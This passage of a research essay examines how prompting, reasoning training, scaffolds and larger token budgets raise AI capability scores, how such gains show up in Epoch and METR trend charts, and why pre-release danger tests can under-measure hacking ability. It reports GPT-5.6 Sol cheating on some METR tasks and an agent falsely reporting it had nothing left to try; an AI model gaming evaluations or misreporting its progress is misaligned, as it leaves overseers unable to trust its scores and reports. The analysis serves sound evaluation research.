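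They suggest two reasons for the drop. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, so it was weak for its training compute and too easy to beat. The newer tests also involved less mathematics. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but think that together the estimates show how much training compute a typical technique is worth.

### Reasoning models

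Ho and Berg (2025), writing for Epoch AI, applied the same idea to reasoning models. They fitted an S-curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

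Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, since users can turn its extended thinking off. Ho and Berg assumed it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that training and thinking contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

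Ho and Berg call several things about their method "quite suspicious". They had few data points, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, and they guessed some of the pairings. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Later GPT models also benefited from better pretraining methods, which makes scores seem to rise faster with compute than they really do. A steeper curve gives a smaller compute-equivalent gain, so the true gain from reasoning may be more than tenfold.

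The compute-equivalent gain also varies by subject. Reasoning models did no better on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, and they barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond.

### One model generation from post-training

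METR expressed a similar gain in model generations instead of compute. In its 2024 companion report, it tested agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. The GPT-4 agents all used the same pretrained model. In METR's basic scaffold, the version without post-training completed 5% of the tasks, even with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. This gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

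METR then improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and by training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If success follows an S-curve like the one above, the scaffold work was equivalent to about a sixth as many orders of magnitude of compute as the post-training, whatever the slope of the curve.

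The 25-point gain from post-training may be too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompting the pretrained model. METR also chose tasks it expected to be of informative difficulty for these agents, which may have exaggerated the differences between them. The scaffold gain may be too low, because METR couldn't train the weights directly and left out several obvious techniques. METR also designed its scaffold mainly for GPT-4. A scaffold designed for GPT-3.5 Turbo might have narrowed the gap between the two models, which would have made the post-training worth more than one model generation.

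### Sudden moves along a smooth curve

Forecasters often combine these factors into effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, estimates that effective compute from pretraining grows more than tenfold a year. It multiplies this by 3 to account for post-training, prompts, tools and scaffolds, for a total of more than 30 times a year. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Epoch AI notes in a 2026 essay on software progress that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

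If effective compute were all that mattered, the score would be

score = F(log C + log g),

where C is training compute, g is the combined gain from every technique in use, and F is a smooth curve. A better prompt changes g overnight but leaves F alone. It takes the model to a score that a larger model would have reached with the old prompt, so only the move is sudden.

The metric-artifact argument would then again cover gains at fixed scale. If F is steep only because the test gives no partial credit, a jump caused by a prompt is as much an artifact as a jump caused by scale. Testers could also predict a technique's effect, since a technique equivalent to ten times the training compute on one test should be equivalent to about ten times on others, and for larger models too.

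*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the best support. They compared 77 pretrained models from 21 families and found that one measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. Within each family, this measure rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though some families got more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues could therefore describe any model by the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

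They then looked at GSM8K scores for direct answers, chain-of-thought prompting, and a majority vote over five chains of thought. Curves fitted to the 47 models trained with the least compute accurately predicted the scores of 30 larger models, with and without the prompting methods. The same approach gave smooth curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Gains from prompting large models can therefore sometimes be predicted from small models, even when the technique seems to start working suddenly as models grow.

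But Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each prompting method, and the chain-of-thought curve was steeper than the one for direct answers. If a single g applied, the two curves would have the same shape, with one shifted to the left. Their approach also needs results from about 10 to 20 models for each method, so it can't predict the effect of a prompt nobody has tried.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers rougher support. It estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ability by about one standard deviation of human performance. The estimate fits both the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams and the gain from o1 to o3 in mathematics and programming competitions. But the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 was in reinforcement-learning compute, which was probably a small part of the total. Similar gains from tenfold increases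 in different quantities don't show that both belong on one axis.

### Different factors on different tests

A single g should be about the same on every test, but the estimates differ widely, even for the same fine-tuned models on two mathematics tests. Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the results of fine-tuning on scientific papers and got a factor of 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 5 on GSM8K. They doubted the first figure, but their more cautious lower bound for MATH was still 67.

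In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with far more data. They used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that the best post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. An S-curve fitted the results well, which supports the idea of a smooth F. If post-training improved every ability by the same factor, newer methods would have shifted the curves to the left on all six tests. The curve hardly moved on four of them but kept rising on hard mathematics problems.

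For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that the best attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of each rise comes from extra pretraining compute, because newer models of the same size usually train on more text. Still, better training methods seem to have improved mathematics much more than factual knowledge, where larger models keep a clear advantage.

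### Factors that grow with scale

Even on a single test, the factor can change with the size of the model. Suppose that a model's score follows one S-curve when it answers directly and a curve twice as steep when it writes out its steps:

| Training compute | Direct answer | With written steps | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 10 |
| 10 | 12% | 50% | 100 |
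| 100 | 27% | 88% | 1,000 |

Both curves are smooth, but the technique doesn't help the smallest model, while it improves the largest model's score as much as 1,000 times the training compute would. It would lower the scores of even smaller models. A tester who measured a factor of 10 at one unit of compute and assumed it was constant would predict a score of 27% for the model with 10 units, when the true score is 50%.

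The definition also becomes ambiguous. A model trained with 10 units of compute that uses written steps gets a score that would take 1,000 units without them, so the gain is a factor of 100. But the gain could also reasonably be defined by how much compute the steps save. A one-unit model with written steps can match the 12% that the 10-unit model scores without them, which makes the gain a factor of 10. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two definitions agree only if the factor is the same at every scale.

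The same problem is central to the recent debate about progress in pretraining. A 2024 study by Ho and others estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from small models to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times as efficient.

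Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes whose value grows with scale. One was a better balance between model size and data. The other, which had a much larger effect, was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. In their experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gave a factor of about 350 for an early transformer. They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

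The measured rate of progress then depends on the starting point. In their example, a developer keeps one modern transformer design and trains ever larger models. Its efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. Steven Byrnes objects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that measuring progress against LSTMs can show years of improvement in algorithms that nobody has changed.

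Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also found that gains don't simply multiply. At small scale, the separate gains from their improvements, including the switch to transformers, multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected the same of prompts and scaffolds but lacked the data to check. If they were right, a tool and a prompt that each give a factor of 10 will usually give less than a factor of 100 together.

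The experiments behind this evidence used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, it is doubtful that results from such small training runs can be extended over five orders of magnitude of compute. The essay estimates overall progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and suggests that much of it may come from better data.

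*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also concludes that the largest gains need large amounts of compute. Three improvements that work at any scale were together equivalent to 3.5 times as much training compute on a small model, compared with 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale. But both studies left out prompting and reinforcement learning, so they show only that compute-equivalent gains can depend on scale.

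The evidence is mixed on whether techniques used after pretraining help larger models more. Chain-of-thought prompting clearly does. Zhang and colleagues found that recently released models raised the best attainable scores on hard mathematics mainly at the high end of pretraining compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study of models that play chess, fine-tuning on the correct moves alone improved first-attempt accuracy at every model size, but its benefit over 16 attempts shrank as models grew.

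### Gains that no amount of scale would match

The third step of the procedure assumes that a large enough model could reach p* without the technique. If the curve for ordinary models levels off at 60% and the technique brings the score to 80%, C′ doesn't exist. This is why Davidson and colleagues give no estimates for many scaffolds. One system they describe used GPT-4 to plan chemical syntheses and control laboratory equipment. A larger model with no connection to the equipment still couldn't make the chemicals.

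The hidden coin is a simpler case, since extra pretraining can't reveal which way up it landed. For problems covered by the serial-computation theorems, a large enough model might exist in theory but would be too big to build. Ho and Berg similarly argue that very large gains from reasoning could correspond to training runs that are "purely fictional" because there isn't enough text for them.

For scaffolds, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents, so that both models have the tools the task requires. A researcher could then find how much larger a model in a basic scaffold must be to match a model in a better one. This would measure the gain from improving the scaffold, but not the gain from having tools at all.

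Byrnes goes further, listing long reasoning, reinforcement learning, tools and interfaces among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. He says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert. His objection is convincing for tools that supply missing information or let a model act, but too strong for reasoning. Larger models without reasoning training get better at mathematics and science questions, so a gain from reasoning can be compared with the gain from more compute, even if the resulting factor is rough.

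The argument from effective compute therefore works best for techniques that make a model better at something larger models also do better, such as carrying out each step of a calculation reliably. For these techniques, the metric-artifact argument can explain why a gain looks so steep on a particular test, but the gain can still arrive suddenly. The compute used to train leading models has grown by four to five times a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, while a technique equivalent to a tenfold increase can be added to an existing model as soon as someone discovers it.

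## Whether elicitation advances break the long-run trend

Charts of the best AI performance over the years look more like lines than staircases, and several became steeper around 2024, when developers began training models to reason. They would look more like staircases if techniques worth a tenfold increase in training compute arrived often and helped with every kind of task.

### Jumps measured in years

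A gain of 20 points on an exam and a gain of 20 minutes in time horizon have no unit in common, but a researcher can convert both into time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. If a measure stood at y₀ at time t₀, had been rising by r a year, and reaches y₁ at time t₁, then

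discontinuity = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀).

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now at 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so it came 95 years early.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends that it thought likely to contain jumps. Twelve had at least one jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend and equaled 100 years or more of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, equaled about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. The two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest, had no jump of even ten years. The contest data included the 2012 victory of AlexNet, the neural network that set off the modern boom in deep learning.

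Whether an elicitation advance breaks the long-run trend depends on which curve the researcher uses for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth had been hyperbolic. Choosing a curve is a bigger problem for language models because their history is much shorter, and their jumps are better measured in months than in years.

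### How steps disappear in an aggregate

Many small steps can add up to a nearly straight line. Suppose new techniques arrive at random, n a year on average, and each adds s points to an index of AI ability. The index then rises by an average of ns points a year, with a standard deviation of s√n, which is 1/√n of the average rise. With an average of 100 techniques a year worth 0.1 points each, the index rises by 10 points a year, give or take one. If there are only four a year, worth 2.5 points each, the average rise is still 10 points but the standard deviation is five, and the steps would be obvious on a chart.

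An index also dilutes the effect of a technique that helps on only one test. Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by up to 60 points, but a 60-point gain on one test would raise a plain average of 40 benchmarks by only 1.5 points.

A second reason to expect smooth progress is that weak versions of a technique usually come first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made this argument about artificial general intelligence in *Takeoff speeds*. A slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first, and it will already have much of the effect. Reasoning partly followed this pattern, since people were prompting models to write out their steps more than two years before OpenAI released a model trained to do so.

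Gradual progress in Christiano's sense can still be very fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he gives a sudden takeoff about a one-third chance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also describes the arguments for a large jump as unconvincing, but treats the question as open.

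The argument works only if the weak version has some value. Half of the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't make half an explosion, which is one reason nuclear weapons are such an extreme case. With elicitation, a weak version may do nothing, as with the failed prompts for reversing a list.

Developers also adopt a technique at different times. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, followed by Google in December, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. An average over the four companies would therefore have risen in stages over five months. A chart of the best model at each date isn't smoothed in this way, because the first company to adopt the technique sets the record alone.

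None of this helps much when one technique improves performance on many tasks at once, because the steps are then no longer independent and an index that averages over tests will show the jump. Reinforcement learning is the best candidate so far for such a technique, because it has improved performance in mathematics, science and programming together.

### The acceleration in Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Such an index has an advantage over any single benchmark in the dispute about scoring rules. In a related index for mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

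1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply success rises with ability. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain in ability of 2.8/a. On a question with a steep curve, the method treats that rise as a small improvement, so a harsh test can't create a large jump in the index by itself. The scale is still a convention, though, and a researcher who stretched its upper end would get a steeper line.

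Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a record, then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend line. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

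The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, after the whole interval for the bend, which makes it harder to credit them with it. But Epoch required the two lines to meet at the bend, so its method couldn't show a sudden jump. If progress jumped and then became steeper, the method would date the bend too early.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, drops the requirement and fits one line to record-setting ordinary models and another to record-setting reasoning models. The ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and the reasoning models by 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the ordinary line at 132.6. The two lines cross if extended back to early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. An April bend is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

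The 4.7-point gap between the lines equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' formula gives a similar answer when applied to the models' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130.0, and 12 weeks later o1-mini reached 136.6. That 6.6-point gain would have taken just over a year at the earlier rate, so it came about 10 months early.

This step is less clear than it looks, because o1-mini falls inside Epoch's 90% range for the next record by an ordinary model at that date, which runs from about 127 to 138. The full o1 model, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, well above the range.

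The earlier rate is uncertain too. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had almost a year before. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. The straight-line rate of about 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. If 11 points a year was already the normal pace by mid-2024, o1-mini was only about four months ahead of the trend, and much of the acceleration had started without reasoning models. But GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error, so the flat year may not be real.

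In its April 2026 report, Epoch tested these possibilities more systematically by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set and comparing how well they predicted the next six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data favour a break in 2024 but don't rule out a gradual speed-up.

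The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this test, models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. However, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, and it is also a reason not to assume that all capabilities sped up.

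### A step and a steeper slope

A forecaster can correct for a one-time step by adding it once, because progress then continues at the old rate from a higher level, but if the slope steepens, the error in a forecast based on the old slope grows every month. AI Impacts found both patterns in older technologies. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press was introduced. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all of them.

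Epoch's lines show both an initial jump and faster progress afterward, and the faster progress matters more. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old line would have been at about 144. The initial jump accounts for fewer than five of those 18 points, and nearly two years of faster progress account for the other 13 or so. At the old rate, covering the whole gap would have taken almost three years.

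A new prompt would produce only a one-time jump in scores, since a user can't add the same prompt twice. Reinforcement learning can produce a sustained rise because developers can keep doing more of it, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. On the index, GPT-4o scored 129 in August 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 a year later. If SemiAnalysis is right that both use the same pretrained model, nearly all of that 21-point gain came from post-training and longer thinking.

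DeepSeek provides a shorter and cleaner comparison. It built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same pretrained model and released them less than a month apart. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the old rate, and their margins of error don't overlap. R1 isn't on the line of record-setters because o1 had already scored higher, so the frontier chart doesn't show a jump that the company, or a tester assigned to its models, would have seen.

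The steeper slope may not last. If it comes from raising reinforcement learning from a small share of training compute to a large one, developers will eventually have to expand their total compute to keep going, and progress could slow again. The steep stretch would then look like one very large step that took several years. Epoch's data showed no clear sign of such a slowdown. The best score had not risen between early June and mid-August 2026, but it was still within the range that the reasoning line predicted.

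### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the other widely used long-run measure. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on the task six times, and fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. METR studies the trend on a logarithmic scale, so steady progress means a constant doubling time.

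In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170. The doubling time was already shorter for recent models, and the new tasks made it shorter still:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
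| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The columns differ because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The choice of tasks can therefore change the slope by about as much as a real advance might. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Epoch fitted the older METR data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which is smaller than the one in Epoch's index but closer in time to the arrival of reasoning models.

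Switching scaffolds had a much smaller effect than switching tasks. METR ran five models on the same tasks in both its old and new testing software, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in the old software and 78 in the new. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals about five weeks of progress, which is too little to show on a chart that covers several years.

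By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But the latest individual results are too uncertain to show whether the slope has changed again:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
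| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

On these central estimates, Opus 4.6 came about three months ahead of trend. The intervals are wide enough that it might not have been early, and a month later GPT-5.4 was back below six hours. Only five of METR's tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

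GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year and a half of progress on the usual trend, and METR considers none of them robust.

### Conflicting evidence from two developers

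Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026 and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

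This second speed-up may have little to do with elicitation. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of it, so it could come from faster work on pretraining, post-training and scaffolds alike. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

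Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, describes steady growth in Google DeepMind's internal capability index, with no significant speed-up. The Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, so the result is not an example of a technique making an existing model more capable.

The Google result is consistent with Epoch's break in 2024, because an index that rose steadily at the faster, post-2024 rate would show no new acceleration. The result counts against the idea that every leading developer's progress sped up again in 2026, but the two companies use different indices, so they can only be compared roughly.

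### Gains that the charts leave out

All these trends depend on how well testers elicited each model's capabilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by giving two forecasts of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One is for agents with a simple scaffold (low elicitation), and the other is for the best agents anyone had built (high elicitation). Both forecasts first predict how highly people will rate future models in head-to-head comparisons, then use that rating to predict the benchmark score.

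One model solved 33% of the problems in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best one. The researchers forecast scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation for the beginning of 2026. So they expected that after a year of model improvements, models in simple scaffolds would still score lower than an existing model already had in the best scaffold. They cautioned that their method left out recent gains from inference compute and might be too conservative.

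Both forecasts rise smoothly, so a tester who always used the simple scaffold would see steady progress, as would one who always used the best available scaffold. The jump appears only when a tester switches from the simple scaffold to the best one, and a chart based on one standard setup doesn't show that switch.

Choosing the best of several setups helps account for differences between setups that testers already know about, but it can't include scaffolds that nobody has invented yet. Aigazine reports that Epoch's index now takes each model's strongest result across settings such as reasoning modes. METR picks a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks and fixes obvious failures before the main test.

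Epoch and METR both plot a model's score at its release date, even when testers re-evaluate the model later, so their charts don't show when a new technique raised the score. In January 2026, METR revised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, and the point moved up but stayed at August 2025. The main cause of that revision was the new set of tasks, but a better scaffold would have changed the chart in the same way, as if users had had the extra ability since release. To record such a jump when it happens, testers would have to keep re-running the same weights as techniques improve and plot the scores by test date.

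## What jumps without retraining mean for danger thresholds

A developer who tests for dangerous abilities only before release misses whatever people later learn to do with the model. The worry about this comes down to a short argument:

1. Some harms require a model whose ability is above a certain level.
2. Better elicitation can lift a released model above that level.
3. The tests before release used weaker elicitation than later users will.
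4. So a model can cross the level with no training run to prompt a new test.

### Whether danger has a threshold

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

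Breaking into a real computer network takes many steps that must all work, so the overall success rate can rise steeply once each step becomes reliable. The danger also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. A 5% success rate may therefore already be dangerous if a failed attempt costs a few dollars and nobody notices it, but it is much less useful to an attacker if the first failure alerts the victim.

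The level also depends on the attacker. AISI says malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing budget, and it uses elicitation experiments to work out what each kind of attacker could get from a model. A plain prompt might be a fair test of what an amateur could get but a poor one for a well-funded group.

A fixed pass mark is therefore only a proxy for danger. But the argument still holds without an exact threshold, as long as a moderate gain in ability greatly increases the risk from some attacks.

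### How much ability is left to bring out

In 2025, AI safety researchers debated online whether released models have a large "overhang" of ability that nobody has yet elicited. The sceptics thought the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. They argued that reinforcement learning already elicits ability thoroughly, so little should be left to gain on the kinds of task a developer trains for, at the token budgets used in training. Scaffolds also seemed to add little. One participant noted that Claude Opus 4 solved about 67% of the problems on a software benchmark with only a command line, and 74% in a better setup. The sceptics also argued that METR's scaffold work in 2024 had gained far less than OpenAI's post-training.

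The sceptics allowed for exceptions. One took the rise of reasoning models as evidence that earlier post-training had left ability unused, and was unsure how much remained. Another guessed that very heavy spending on inference could match six to twelve months of progress, and thought it plausible that a decent elicitation effort would make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. This last possibility matters more for a test of dangerous abilities than the sceptics' general view does.

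The other side pointed out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what it could do, and people discovered more as their prompts and scaffolds improved. The sceptics asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. The other side replied that people in three years will know techniques that nobody can name today. That is probably true, but it would be true in any year, so it is weak evidence about the size of the overhang now.

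A better question to come out of the debate is whether the leading model of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could, with the best elicitation now known, match today's. Answering it would take a lot of work on old models, but most elicitation research goes into new ones.

An experiment from June 2026 suggests that large gains can remain available without retraining on unusual tasks. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems to a hidden judge's taste, using a limited number of the judge's scores as feedback. With large budgets, the agent normally stopped long before using all the available scores. The experimenters told it that near-perfect results were possible and gave it general advice on how to search for them. They also occasionally replaced it with a fresh copy that received a summary of the work so far. Together, these changes roughly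 doubled its final score. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, telling it that high scores were possible was alone enough to raise the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale.

Cruder methods did badly. When the scaffold only told the agent to keep working, the agent reported in 13 of 15 runs that it had nothing left to try, although on average more than half of its budget was unused. A tester reading those transcripts could easily have mistaken the point where the agent stopped for the limit of the model's ability.

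The experiment covered only one family of tasks, and the most helpful sentence revealed that a high score was achievable, which a tester might not know. An attacker might know it, however, if someone else had already succeeded.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the overhang depends on the task. It should be small on tasks developers have trained heavily for and larger on others. METR raised this possibility about its 2024 results. Its tasks were not specifically dangerous, and abilities relevant to serious threats might be further from what OpenAI had already optimised, which would leave more room for easy improvements. The gain also varies greatly between setups, from 60 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 to almost nothing in METR's comparison of four coding scaffolds.

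Models gain a lot on hacking tasks when testers let them run for longer. This happens even though hacking is close to the software work that developers train for, which should make it a good case for the sceptics.

### Tests that stop too early

In 2024, METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, so testers lost little by stopping there. This is no longer true for hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, models released since November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let AISI's agents solve about another 8% of its tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

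Even at 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testers spend far more in total because they run many tasks several times each, but an attacker with one target doesn't have that expense. The usual caps therefore excluded results that a private individual could afford to obtain.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had used the smaller budget in its earlier estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing, and had noted then that the cap might make those estimates too low. This is direct evidence that a leading government tester measured a dangerous ability with weaker elicitation than was available.

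The same work helps explain why token caps matter so much. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, a simulated attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for a model that could finish the attack with more tokens.

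Other subjects respond very differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit repeated answers:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
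| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because the usual token budget was already large. HealthBench is a clearer case of a test insensitive to extra tokens, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

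McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's results on 71 hacking exercises, where all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. In those exercises, the models got feedback on whether they had succeeded. Attackers often get the same feedback, because they can see whether a break-in worked. Someone trying to make a toxin can't get it from a computer alone, and AISI expects extra compute to help less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. The hacking results therefore can't be applied to biological weapons.

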